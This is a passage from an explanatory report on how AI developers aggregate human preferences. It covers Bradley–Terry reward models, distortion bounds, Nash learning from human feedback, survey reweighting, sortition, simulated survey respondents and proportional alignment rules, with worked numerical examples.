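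The general theorem, which Halpern and colleagues attribute to Ge and co-authors, covers a broad class of loss functions, so replacing Bradley–Terry with another common loss would not necessarily help, but changing the weights might. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that Hollender and Kraiczy found a weighting of the Bradley–Terry loss that enforces unanimity and consistency with pairwise majorities. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes an alternative that adapts a voting rule to linear reward models.

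### Identical comparisons from different populations

Even perfect data on every pair may not show which response does people the most good on average. Suppose each person's preference has a strength, measured on the Bradley–Terry scale, and that stronger preferences make their choices more consistent. Two populations compare a detailed answer with a brief one:

| Population | 20% of people | 80% of people | Share of choices for the detailed answer | Average advantage of the detailed answer |
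| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Prefer detailed by 2.20 | Prefer brief by 0.41 | 50% | 0.12 |
| Second | Prefer brief by 2.20 | Prefer detailed by 0.41 | 50% | −0.12 |

In the first population, the minority chooses the detailed answer 90% of the time and the majority chooses it 40% of the time, so the population as a whole chooses it 50% of the time (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40%). The second population has the reverse preferences and also splits evenly. If it replaced the first, new comparisons would look exactly like the old ones, even though the answer that benefits people more on average had changed.

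The information disappears because choices do not move in proportion to the strength of a preference. A strength of 2.20 is more than five times 0.41, but it moves a person's choices only four times as far from an even split. Halpern and colleagues explain that averages could be recovered reliably only if the relationship were linear.

### How much average benefit can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang measured how serious this problem can be in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025). Each response gives each person a benefit, or utility, between 0 and 1. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility the system could have achieved to the average utility it achieves after training. A distortion of 2 means that the average utility may be only half of what it could have been.

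The results depend on β, which describes how reliably people choose what is better for them. Someone comparing two responses picks the first with probability σ(β × (first utility − second utility)). If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

Without a limit on how far training may move the system, standard reward-model training picks the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues proved that its distortion is at most the square of this formula.

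| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for the Borda winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | More than 99.9% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More reliable choices allow greater losses because, when people almost always choose what they prefer, a slight preference and a strong one produce the same data.

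The proof that some loss is unavoidable uses a small minority who get a utility of 1 from one special response and nothing from the others. Everyone else gets a tiny benefit from every response except the special one. Gölz and colleagues chose the sizes of the two groups so that every comparison splits evenly. The developer therefore cannot find the special response, even though it gives the highest average utility.

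For large β, the Borda winner's worst-case distortion is at least about β, roughly twice the best possible guarantee. These bounds are of little use for estimating the loss in an ordinary consultation, because they describe worst cases and a developer would need to know β to apply them. They are more useful for comparing methods.

In the older theory, where people always choose the response they prefer, the worst case grows with the number of options. This is a problem when a language model can generate thousands of responses. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) addresses this by assuming that utility depends linearly on a set of features. Its bounds depend on the number of features instead of the number of responses, so adding a duplicate response does not weaken them.

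### When raters judged different responses from those the system produces

Developers usually limit how far training can move a system from its starting model, often called the reference model. This limit can make standard training much worse if raters compared responses that the reference model rarely produces.

The following example uses the structure of a proof by Gölz and colleagues, with β = 5. Three responses give people these utilities:

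| People | Response X | Response Y | Response Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 97% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |

Raters would choose X over Y 71% of the time, but Y beats Z slightly more often than X does (3.6% of the time compared with 3.2%). If Z makes up 99% of the pool, raters hardly ever compare X with Y, so Y gets a higher score than X.

Suppose the reference model produces X and Y equally often and almost never produces Z. The limit on training keeps Z too rare to matter, so training can in effect only shift the system between X and Y. It shifts the system towards Y, even though Y has an average utility of 0.03 and X has 0.194. Gölz and colleagues proved that the loss in examples like this can grow exponentially with β.

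A developer could cause this mismatch by collecting comparisons of an old model's responses and using them to train a new model that writes differently. Even if the raters and their opinions stayed the same, they would mostly have compared responses unlike the ones the new model writes.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) gives a more favourable account of standard training. It analyses a version that clips the scores so that no response can have an extremely high or low one. In a representative case, this version's distortion grows roughly in proportion to β × B. Here B is a limit on the logarithm of the ratio between how often a response appears in the comparisons and how often the reference model produces it. Because of the logarithm, distortion grows slowly as the ratio rises. A response that is 100 times more common in the comparisons than in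 the reference model's output contributes about 4.6 to B, and one that is 10,000 times more common contributes twice that, about 9.2.

If the two frequencies match, standard training comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. According to the plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, disagreement among users does not usually make this training fail on its own.

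The two papers share an author, Nika Haghtalab, and do not contradict each other. The exponential loss requires a severe mismatch, and Gölz and colleagues had left the matched case open. The later result assumes clipped scores and weakens as the mismatch grows. So "decent" seems a fair description of standard training when raters compare recent responses from the model the developer is about to train, but optimistic when the comparisons are old.

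Gölz and colleagues showed that if the developer does not draw the two responses in a comparison independently, the loss can be unlimited even for a fixed β. They raise this concern about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that asks users to compare responses from two anonymous language models. Chatbot Arena also fits a Bradley–Terry model, and it shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

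### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback searches for a system whose responses raters would prefer at least half the time, on average, over those of any other permitted system. It does this without giving each response a single score. For one prompt with a fixed list of responses and no limit on training, the result is a maximal lottery. In practice, developers approximate this solution by training a system against versions of itself.

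Gölz and colleagues proved that this method achieves the lowest distortion any method can guarantee, whatever pool the comparisons came from and however tight the limit on training. This is because a system that does not lose on average to any permitted rival also does not lose to the one with the highest average utility. Comparisons are an imperfect guide to utility, but they are good enough to limit how far the system's average utility can fall below that rival's. In the example with X, Y and Z, the method's distortion would be at most 2.53, while standard training had a distortion of more than six.

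The theorem assumes unlimited data. In practice, the developer still needs enough comparisons of X and Y to learn that most people prefer X, and this takes longer when the pair is rarely compared. Exact copies of a response don't affect maximal lotteries, but Halpern and colleagues report that near-copies can change the result, even when the difference is tiny. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that some of the theory connecting such methods to social choice is still at the preprint stage and not settled practice.

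The guarantee also covers only the average over the whole population that supplied the comparisons. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that the guarantee does not extend to groups within that population. A group could therefore do badly under the method, and the overall result could get worse if that group later grew.

They propose a version that gives the same guarantee to every group on a list, including overlapping groups. It uses information about users, such as their settings, to give different people different responses, which can be better for everyone. If half the users benefit only from one response and the other half only from another, any fixed mixture gives an average utility of 0.5, but giving each half its preferred response gives 1.

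In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08 under this method, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning. The comparisons were simulated from the ratings, and choosing coffee is much simpler than deciding how an AI system should handle a medical question.

The developer has to list the groups before training and be able to recognise their members afterwards. To reach the same accuracy for a group that makes up 1% of users as for one that makes up half, the developer needs about 50 times as many comparisons in total. Newcomers who do not belong to a listed group of similar people get little protection, even if they become a large share of users.

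### What a second comparison reveals

A developer can recover some of the lost information by having each rater make more than one comparison and recording which answers came from the same person. If each rater gives only one answer, a population that is indifferent between two responses looks the same as one evenly split between strong opposing preferences.

If a developer asked the first population in the earlier table the same question twice, and people answered independently each time, 58% would give the same answer both times, compared with 50% if everyone were indifferent. The developer would learn that preferences differ, but not that the minority's preference for detail is the stronger one, because 58% of the second population would also give matching answers. Asking a third time would distinguish the two populations, because about 20% of the first would choose the detailed answer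 all three times, compared with 17% of the second.

Asking each person about different pairs is more practical than repeating the same pair, because people may remember and repeat their first answer. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to identify how preferences are distributed, if the preferences depend on known features of the responses and meet some mild conditions. Other researchers obtained a similar result by asking people to choose the best of three responses. The time someone takes to choose may also indicate how strong their preference is.

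This information would also let developers pursue goals other than the highest average utility. Suppose one response gives everyone a utility of 2, and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2, but a developer might reasonably prefer the first because it treats everyone alike. With only one comparison per person, the developer could not tell which response that is.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show what a developer could do after estimating each person's preferences separately. They assume that person n's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, with weights θₙ. If the developer gives person n a share wₙ of the influence, the average preference is

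θ̄ = w₁θ₁ + … + w_Nθ_N.

A system that always chooses the better of two responses according to θ̄ produces the highest weighted average utility. This holds for each request separately, so θ̄ remains the best basis for choosing when some requests become more or less common. Standard training lacks this property because its scores depend on which comparisons the raters made. Wojtowicz and colleagues also cite a finding that pooling everyone's answers gives a different result from averaging individual choice probabilities, and that the difference depends on how widely preferences vary.

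The method works only if the chosen features capture everything people care about, including in requests nobody foresaw. It also treats one person's strength of preference as comparable with another's. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who answers consistently appears to have strong preferences, but they may just be careful. A developer that used the estimates without checking for this could give careful raters more influence over the system than raters who care just as much but answer less consistently.

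## Can results be extended to people who were not asked?

A developer can learn a good deal about its raters from repeated comparisons, but nothing directly about the patients, pupils or people in new countries who start using the system later. The surest way to learn what those people want is to ask them. If that is too slow or expensive, the developer can adjust the answers it already has, choose participants who resemble the wider population, or use a model to predict the missing answers.

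### Reweighting and the break-even share

Reweighting keeps each group's measured opinion and changes how much the group counts. *Bounding MrP* (2026), which deals with estimating regional opinion from national surveys, gives the standard formula:

estimated support = Σ (group's share of the new population × group's measured support),

where the sum runs over all the groups. Suppose a developer asks two groups whether they support each of two proposals for a specification.

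| | Proposal A | Proposal B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Support in group 1 | 80% | 55% |
| Support in group 2 | 40% | 65% |
| Sample that is 70% group 1 | 68% | 58% |
| Population that is 30% group 1 | 52% | 62% |

A leads by 25 points in group 1 and B leads by 25 points in group 2, so the lead changes when group 1 makes up exactly 50% of the population. In general, if A leads by d₁ in group 1 and B leads by d₂ in group 2, the proposals tie when group 1's share is

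d₂ / (d₁ + d₂).

The result changes only if the population crosses this break-even share, which was 20 percentage points from the sample in the table. If B had led by only 5 points in group 2, the break-even share would have been 5/30, or about 17%, and A would have won in both populations. If A had led in both groups, no mix could have reversed the result. A developer could publish the break-even share with the result, so that anyone who later learns who the users are can check whether the result still holds. With more than two groups, the developer could calculate a share for each group while keeping the others in proportion.

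The break-even share is only as accurate as the measurements used to calculate it. If just 50 participants belong to group 2, their 40% support for A has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points at the 95% confidence level. B's 25-point lead in the group is even less certain, with a margin of error of 19 points if people's views on the two proposals are unrelated. A true lead of 6 to 44 points would put the break-even share between about 19% and 64%, even if the developer knew group 1's opinion exactly. That range includes 30%, so the developer can't be confident that B leads in a population with 30% in group 1.

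### When people in the same group think differently

Reweighting assumes that each group's rate of support for an option is the same in both populations. For example, the members of group 2 who use the system later must support A at the same rate as those who took part. Giordano, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification*, call this condition invariance. They also require overlap, meaning that every kind of person in the new population must have had some chance of appearing in the sample.

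Giordano and colleagues use the example of a Twitter survey of 4,364 women married to men, 46% of whom had kept their surname. They reweighted the answers to match the US population by age, education, state and decade of marriage. Multilevel regression with poststratification, which predicts opinion in small groups partly from similar groups, lowered the estimate to 29%. Raking, which adjusts people's weights until the sample's total for each characteristic matches the population's, lowered it to 26%. Both estimates are right only if those four characteristics capture whatever affects the decision. If women with public careers were more likely both to use Twitter and to keep their surnames, both estimates would still be too high.

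Large adjustments also make an estimate less precise. Raking gave many of the women more than 30 times the average weight, so a few answers could change the result substantially. The raked estimate had a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for the multilevel method and less than 0.8 for a simple random sample of the same size.

The groups a developer uses to adjust its results may leave out traits that affect people's views. Flanders and Nungsari found that more secular reasoning was associated with a more favourable view of AI in one value group and, more tentatively, a less favourable view in another. A developer that recorded how secular its participants were, but little else about their outlook, could therefore adjust its results in the wrong direction.

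A group may also be missing from the sample. Reweighting cannot correct for this because there are no answers from the group to reweight, and a multilevel model can estimate the group's answers only by assuming that the group resembles others. The developer also needs to know how many people in the new population belong to each group. A census supplies these numbers for a country, but a developer may know very little about its own users.

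Even within a well-chosen group, people who agree to take part may differ from those who decline. *Bayesian hierarchical weighting adjustment and survey inference* (2017) notes that reweighting implicitly treats everyone in a group as equally likely to be included. Someone who spends an evening discussing AI is probably not typical of others of the same age and education.

Reweighting can make an estimate worse when this assumption fails. It removes the error that arises because some groups take part more readily than others, but not the error that arises because participants differ from non-participants within each group. *On the Use of Auxiliary Variables in Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2020) shows that reweighting helps exactly when the two errors have the same sign or the error it removes is more than twice as large as the one it leaves. Suppose the uneven mix of groups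 raises measured support by 10 points. If opponents within each group are less willing to take part than supporters, measured support rises further, so reweighting helps. If supporters are less willing and this lowers measured support by 8 points, the raw result is 2 points too high, but the reweighted result is 8 points too low.

The difference between people who answer surveys and people who do not matters more as response rates fall. Arletti, Tanturri and Paccagnella (2025), in *Making Online Polls More Accurate*, report that the European Social Survey's response rate fell from 60% in 2004 to 40% in 2024. They also cite costs of $192 for a face-to-face interview and $10 for an online one, which helps explain why AI developers recruit online. The American Association for Public Opinion Research has advised against claiming that opt-in online panels are representative.

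### Random selection and quotas

A developer can reduce the need for adjustment by choosing participants more carefully. The most relevant experience comes from citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected members of the public deliberate on policy. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) describes the ideal case, in which organisers draw names from the whole population and everyone drawn takes part. Each person then has the same chance of selection, so every group gets its proportional share of seats on average, even groups the organisers never thought of, such as people who distrust doctors. A particular draw can still be uneven. A group that makes up 10% of the population would average 10 seats out of 100 but could easily get 5 or 15.

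In practice, only 2–5% of people accept an invitation, and some groups volunteer more than others. Organisers therefore invite a large random sample and use quotas to choose the panel from the volunteers. Quotas guarantee the panel's make-up on each characteristic they cover, such as exactly 50 women among 100 members, but not on combinations of characteristics. A panel with 50 women and 50 people under 40 could consist of 50 older women and 50 younger men, with no young women.

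Quotas also give volunteers unequal chances of selection. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) points out that exactly equal chances are impossible when the panel has to correct a skewed pool. If half of 1,000 volunteers are graduates but the quota gives graduates 20 of the 100 seats, each graduate has a 4% chance and each non-graduate has a 16% chance.

This inequality can be fair to the population as a whole, because it offsets graduates' greater readiness to volunteer. Flanigan and colleagues propose making a volunteer's chance of selection proportional to 1/q, where q is the probability that the person would accept an invitation. A volunteer with a q of 1% would have five times the chance of one with a q of 5%. Everyone's overall chance of being invited, volunteering and being selected would then be nearly equal. But organisers have to estimate q from the characteristics they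 record, and the method assumes that nobody's q is zero, so it cannot represent people who would never volunteer.

Many panels can satisfy the same quotas, so the method of choosing among them also matters. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) reports tests, based on real assemblies, that left out the quotas for one characteristic, such as age, and calculated how often each method would meet them by chance. Widely used methods make volunteers' chances of selection as equal as possible, but they draw from a small set of panels, and for a fair number of the omitted characteristics, none of those panels met the quotas. Choosing at random from all valid panels did better, but gave the volunteer least likely to be selected an average chance of 3.4%, compared with 8.0% under one of the methods designed for equality.

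This test matters for AI consultations because organisers rarely set quotas for attitudes to AI. Choosing at random among valid panels makes the method less likely to exclude an attitude by accident, but it cannot correct a pool in which volunteers of every age and education level are unusually enthusiastic about AI. If the system's users change after the consultation, even a panel that perfectly matched the old users will need to be reweighted or replaced.

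### Simulated participants

A developer who has no participants from a particular group might ask a language model to answer as members of that group would. Researchers call this silicon sampling. The model receives a description of a person, such as their age, sex and country, and answers survey questions from that person's point of view.

Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, tested how well two small open language models could simulate the answers of 685 people from each of 30 countries to 42 European Social Survey questions. When the better of the two models was given only each person's gender, age and birth year, the median correlation between its country averages and the real ones was −0.03 across questions. Adding the country's name raised this to 0.52, but richer descriptions did not consistently improve the results. Within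 a country, the median correlation between real and simulated answers was at most 0.028 for all four main combinations of model and prompt. A simple statistical model fitted to the real answers reached 0.21 using five demographic facts.

These models had apparently learned something about countries but almost nothing about how people within a country differ. Even for country means, a developer with good data from neighbouring countries would have got more accurate estimates by averaging that data than by using a language model. On the median question, the neighbours' average missed a country's true mean by about 6% of the answer scale, compared with 18% for the simulation.

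The simulation even ranked countries backwards on some questions, including whether same-sex couples should have the right to adopt. Most of these reversals came from giving the model a numerical scale without saying what its ends meant, and labelling the ends in words largely corrected them. On the 22 questions used to test this, the labels also raised the median correlation within countries from 0.010 to 0.079, still far below 0.21. Results from testing simulated participants in one format therefore may not hold in another.

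In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) found serious errors even in newer and larger models. They tested six models on 100 questions from each of two US surveys. They treated each person's full set of answers as a point, rather than comparing average answers, and measured the distance from each real person to the nearest simulated one. They then divided the 95th percentile of these distances by the same percentile for distances between real people. A ratio of 1 means the simulated people cover the real ones as well as another human sample would.

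| Source of the answers | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| Each answer drawn separately from the real distribution | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Answers drawn so as to keep correlations between pairs of questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |

The six models did worse than drawing each answer separately, a method that ignores correlations between a person's answers. The comparison is a little unfair to the models because the two statistical methods used the real people's answers, which a developer would not have for a group that was not consulted. In further tests with stronger models, more reasoning or a longer record of earlier answers, some models did almost as well as drawing answers separately, or better, but none matched the statistical method that kept the correlations.

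A specification depends on combinations of answers, so a simulation could correctly reproduce support for each principle and still be wrong about whether a majority accepts what the principles require together.

### Too little disagreement within groups

Simulated groups also tend to be too uniform. In Wang's test, the spread of simulated answers was about 60% of the real spread. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that simulated samples for Singapore kept on average only 23–24% of the real spread on World Values Survey questions, but 66–70% on homosexuality, which the models seemed to treat as a contested subject there. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025), which compares simulated and real Americans by demographic group, warns that such uniformity can reinforce misconceptions about how much groups differ and how alike their members are.

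Losing the variety of opinion within a group can change a decision. In an extreme case, a model would give every simulated member of group 2 the group's majority view on proposals A and B, which would raise the group's support for B from 65% to 100% and lower its support for A from 40% to zero. If group 1 makes up 70% of the population, the developer would conclude that B leads by 68.5% to 56%, when A actually leads by 68% to 58%. The break-even share for group 1 would rise from 50% to 80%. Simulating more people wouldn't help, because the larger sample would contain the same error.

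Wang concludes that researchers can use silicon sampling for exploratory rankings of countries once they have checked it question by question, but not to draw conclusions about individuals or how much opinions vary. Developers can therefore probably use it only for tasks such as finding confusing questions before a real consultation. They often have no real answers to check the simulated ones against for the groups they most want to simulate.

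### Virtual democracy

Models do better when they learn from a person's own answers. Wang cites a 2024 study by Park and colleagues in which AI agents used people's interviews or survey answers to predict what they would say. The agents predicted people's answers 82–86% as accurately as those people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

Virtual democracy uses models of individuals to vote on new cases. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) proposes a version in which people compare pairs of outcomes and the system learns a model of each person's preferences. It then combines these into one model of the whole group. When a new case arises, it predicts how the group would rank the options and applies a voting rule. The researchers tried this on dilemmas for self-driving cars, using 18.3 million comparisons from 1.3 million visitors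 to the Moral Machine website.

The method can extend a consultation to cases nobody foresaw, but the voters are still the people who took part. To add someone new, a developer needs at least a few of their answers, as with the new jurors in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*. Otherwise the developer has to guess their preferences from their background, which has the same problems as silicon sampling.

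Even people who were asked may give too few answers to model their individual preferences. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) reports that 13 comparisons per Moral Machine respondent produced inaccurate individual models, so it used one model per country as the voters. Each country's model is based on more data but produces only one choice per case, so the country's vote doesn't reflect the views of people who disagree with their compatriots.

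Combining individual models can also remove disagreement. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, for the kind of group model they used, the same option wins under plurality, Borda and other common voting rules. This happens because the model treats people's rankings as random variation around one shared set of values. The 23 people in the political advice example, whose rankings produced three different winners, do not fit that assumption. If each person's model voted separately, their disagreement would remain, and the developer would have to choose a voting rule.

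Some systems instead average people's models directly, which can override a minority almost every time. Suppose 51% of people weigh the features of a response in exactly the opposite way to the other 49%. The average points in the same direction as the majority's weights, so it ranks every pair as the majority does. In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) propose a different average, based on the angles between people's weights. Under certain assumptions about the cases, it agrees with each group, over time, on at least a share of comparisons proportional to the group's size. On three real datasets, people's preferences were similar enough that ordinary averaging also met this standard. The two averages differed clearly only when the researchers selected data with more disagreement.

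Prediction errors also affect some voting rules more than others. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, proved that the Borda count is likely to give the same result on noisy predictions as on people's true preferences, but that a wide family of rules based on pairwise majorities is not robust in this way. Borda adds up many comparisons, so random errors tend to cancel out, whereas a few errors can reverse a close pairwise vote. A developer that prefers majority rule for real votes could therefore reasonably use Borda for predicted ones. Neither kind of rule corrects errors that all point the same way, such as a model's tendency to predict the same opinion for everyone in a group.

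### Prediction and consent

Even if a developer could perfectly predict how a group would vote, the group's members could still object that nobody had asked them. A doctor who correctly predicts that a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask. Someone who takes part in a consultation can refuse, challenge the options, or raise a concern that the organisers missed. A simulated participant has no authority to do these things on a real person's behalf.

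A defender of prediction could fairly reply that ordinary consultations have the same flaw. When a developer consults 1,000 people about a system with millions of users, nearly all the users have consented to nothing, so the consultation does not amount to public consent. Unlike simulation, though, random selection gives people a chance to take part, and those who do can speak for themselves.

According to OpenAI's report on its ten grants, some participants were nervous about the use of AI in writing policy and wanted to know when and how organisers used it. The Collective Dialogues team found that people still saw an AI-assisted process as trustworthy and legitimate when it included steps without AI, such as expert editing or a final vote. Two teams also found that taking part made people more likely to think the public could help guide AI. People miss this benefit if a developer only simulates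 them.

Developers can avoid much of the objection by using predictions to decide whom to consult next. If a model predicts that an unconsulted group would reject a principle, the developer has good reason to consult its members before adopting the principle. A prediction that they would accept it is a much weaker reason to leave them out, because simulations tend to understate disagreement within a group.

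## Which rules are designed for a population that is unknown or will change?

Consulting people again takes time, and developers often have to release a system before they know who will use it. Researchers have proposed several ways to prepare for this, each suited to a different kind of change.

| Approach | Change it can cope with | What the developer still has to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protect the least satisfied group | Any change in the sizes of known groups | What each group wants |
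| Give groups influence in proportion to size | Small changes in size, which alter the result only slightly | How large each group is now |
| Maximise average welfare | Changes in how often people make each request | How strongly people prefer one response to another |
| Learn a voting rule from data | New electorates that resemble the training examples | What future electorates will look like |
| Write separate specifications or consult again | Any change, once the people concerned have answered | Who is entitled to be asked |

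### Protecting the least satisfied group

Proposals A and B from the earlier reweighting example illustrate this. The last column gives expected support if the developer picks at random, with a one-in-five chance of choosing A.

| | Proposal A | Proposal B | A one time in five, otherwise B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group 1 | 80% | 55% | 60% |
| Group 2 | 40% | 65% | 60% |
| Lowest support | 40% | 55% | 60% |

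Support in the whole population is an average of the support in each group, weighted by group size, so it can't fall below support in the least satisfied group. Proposal B therefore has at least 55% support in every possible mix of the two groups, and a developer can rely on this without knowing the future mix.

A random choice can improve the guarantee. If the developer picks A with probability q, expected support is 55 + 25q percent in group 1 and 65 − 25q percent in group 2. Both equal 60% when q is one-fifth, and any other q leaves one group below 60%. But the guarantee is only an average over draws. If the developer draws once and gets A, only 40% of group 2 supports the result.

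This protection means giving up some support. If group 1 is 70% of the population, A has 68% support, 8 percentage points more than the random choice. If group 1 is 30%, B has 62% support, only 2 points more than the random choice. A developer with good information about its users may reasonably find the rule too cautious.

If a third group then arrives, of whom 70% support A and 20% support B, the guarantee for B falls from 55% to 20%, and the guarantee for the random choice falls from 60% to 30% (0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 20%). If the developer had known about this group, it could have chosen A with probability 60% and B with probability 40%. Expected support would then have been 70% in group 1 and 50% in each of the others, so even the best possible guarantee would have been lower than the earlier 60%.

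The original guarantee also covers some new groups. A group with 60% support for each proposal is covered because it has the same opinions overall as an equal mix of groups 1 and 2. A group with only 20% support for B couldn't match any mix of the two, because at least 55% of each group supports B.

A very small group can also control the result. If the population is 30% group 1, 69% group 2 and 1% group 3, switching to the new random choice lowers overall expected support from 59.7% to 56%. That drop may be justified if the 1% would otherwise suffer serious harm, but probably not if they just dislike the assistant's tone. Small groups are hard to measure, so the group that looks least satisfied may only look that way because of sampling error.

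MaxMin-RLHF, which Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, was an early way to train language models on this principle. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual form of training with a reward model. In MaxMin-RLHF, the model is trained to satisfy the least satisfied group of raters as much as possible, rather than to get the highest average score.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) objects that methods like this generally need to know which raters belong to which group. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe MaxMin-RLHF as using latent preference types, which a developer infers from people's choices. Inferring the types would remove the need for group labels, but it cannot reveal a type that nobody in the sample belongs to.

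### Influence in proportion to size

Kim and colleagues want a system to produce each group's favourite response roughly in proportion to the group's share of the population. Suppose 51% of people prefer response x to response y. Without a limit on training, systems trained with either standard RLHF or Nash learning produce x every time. If support for x then falls to 49%, retraining makes them switch entirely to y. A proportional system would go from producing x 51% of the time to 49%.

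This makes a proportional system less sensitive to small changes, even if the developer is slow to update it, but doesn't protect it against large ones. If a group grows from 20% to 70% of users and the developer doesn't update the system, it still produces that group's favourite only 20% of the time.

The proposal rests on two axioms. Let wₖ be the share of people who rank response k first, and let πₖ be the probability that the system produces it. Population-proportional alignment requires

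πₖ ≥ α × wₖ for every response k,

where α is greater than 0 and at most 1. An α of 1 means that the system matches the shares exactly. The other axiom, population-bounded manipulability, limits what a response's supporters can gain by misreporting their preferences. However they do so, the probability of their favourite can be at most

γ₁ × wₖ + γ₂, where γ₁ > 0 and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1.

A group can therefore make its favourite certain only if it is the whole population.

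Picking a participant at random and adopting their favourite satisfies both axioms perfectly. But a developer that has only the totals from pairwise comparisons cannot do this, because the totals may not reveal how many people rank each response first. Suppose half of a group ranks three responses a, c, b and the other half ranks them b, c, a. Every pairwise vote is a tie. The votes would also all tie if the two halves had opposite rankings with a or b in the middle. Any method must give at least one response a probability of no more than one-third, and that response could be the favourite of half the people. So no method can guarantee an α above 2/3 from these totals. Kim and colleagues prove that, for M responses, no method that uses only pairwise totals can guarantee an α above 2/M.

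Their algorithm works with upper limits instead. Let uₖ be the lowest share of votes that response k gets against any rival. The people who rank k first prefer it to every rival, so their share cannot exceed uₖ. The system then produces k with probability uₖ divided by the sum of all the limits. For the 23 people who voted on political advice, this gives:

| Response | Worst pairwise result | Probability | People who rank it first |
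| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advise | 8 of 23 | 28% | 35% |
| Balance | 11 of 23 | 38% | 39% |
| Decline | 10 of 23 | 34% | 26% |

The three limits add up to 29/23, so the developer knows, without seeing anyone's full ranking, that every response has at least 23/29, or 79%, of its proportional probability. By comparison, the maximal lottery for the same votes gave "decline" a probability of only 9%.

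The limit on manipulation is looser. Kim and colleagues prove that a group with share w of the population can raise its favourite's probability to at most (1 + w)/2, so a group of 20% can raise it to at most 60%.

A proportional system also cannot always elect the Condorcet winner. If 51% of people rank x first, a rule that always elects the Condorcet winner must produce x every time, so the other 49% get no share of the responses. The algorithm multiplies each uₖ by e^(β × uₖ), and a developer sets β to choose a position between the two aims. A higher β favours the responses with the best worst-case result.

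Kim and colleagues tested the new algorithm on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Standard RLHF chose films that people preferred to a random film 78% of the time, but its α was zero because it never chose some people's favourites. With β at zero, the new algorithm had an α of 0.49, but people preferred its choices to a random film only 60% of the time. With a high β, it matched standard RLHF on both measures.

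The effect was smaller in a more realistic test on a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B. Compared with a common training method, the algorithm raised α from 0.38 to 0.50 for preferences about style, but only from 0.13 to 0.14 for preferences about the level of expertise. It lowered the win rate by about 1 percentage point in both cases. GPT-4.1 supplied the comparisons and classified the responses, so the test is weak evidence of how real groups would judge the result.

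Proportionality also considers only people's favourites. In the example where every vote ties, an exactly proportional system would never produce c, even if everybody found it acceptable. A proportional rule is a poor way to set restrictions, because users could keep asking until they got a permissive answer, as with a lottery redrawn for each conversation.

Standard training is less one-sided if the developer does not optimize the system as far as possible. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a system that chooses between two responses with the probabilities its reward model predicts. They prove that its average effect on each person's welfare is the same as if it followed the choice of a randomly drawn rater for each request. But the proof requires each request to be as common in use as in training, so the equivalence may no longer hold if what users ask changes.

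### Proportionality over many decisions

A fixed rule can also share influence without randomness, because different groups can get their way on different decisions. One such rule is the angle-based average that Baharav and colleagues proposed, which represents each group's priorities as an arrow showing how the group weighs the features of a response. If responses are equally likely to differ in every direction, two groups whose arrows are d degrees apart agree on a share 1 − d/180 of comparisons. They therefore agree half the time when their arrows are at right angles, and never when their arrows are opposite.

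The proposed rule, the angular mean, chooses the direction that minimises the sum of each group's share multiplied by its squared angle from that direction. Baharav and colleagues prove that a group with share s is never more than (1 − s) × 180 degrees away from the chosen direction, so the rule's result matches the group's on at least a share s of comparisons.

Suppose 60% of people want exactly the opposite of what the other 40% want. The angular mean is 72 degrees from the larger group and 108 degrees from the smaller one, so its choices match the larger group's 60% of the time and the smaller group's 40% of the time. Ordinary averaging would match the larger group every time. If the groups later swap sizes, the old weights will still match the group that is now smaller 60% of the time until the developer recalculates them.

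The rule achieves this balance in an odd way. If one group wants longer answers and the other wants shorter ones, no weight on length alone can satisfy both, so the angular mean has to give most of the weight to something neither group cares about, perhaps the number of headings. Each group then gets its share of favourable decisions largely by coincidence, which the developer would find hard to defend to either. When the groups are less directly opposed, the rule needs to put less weight on features that neither cares about.

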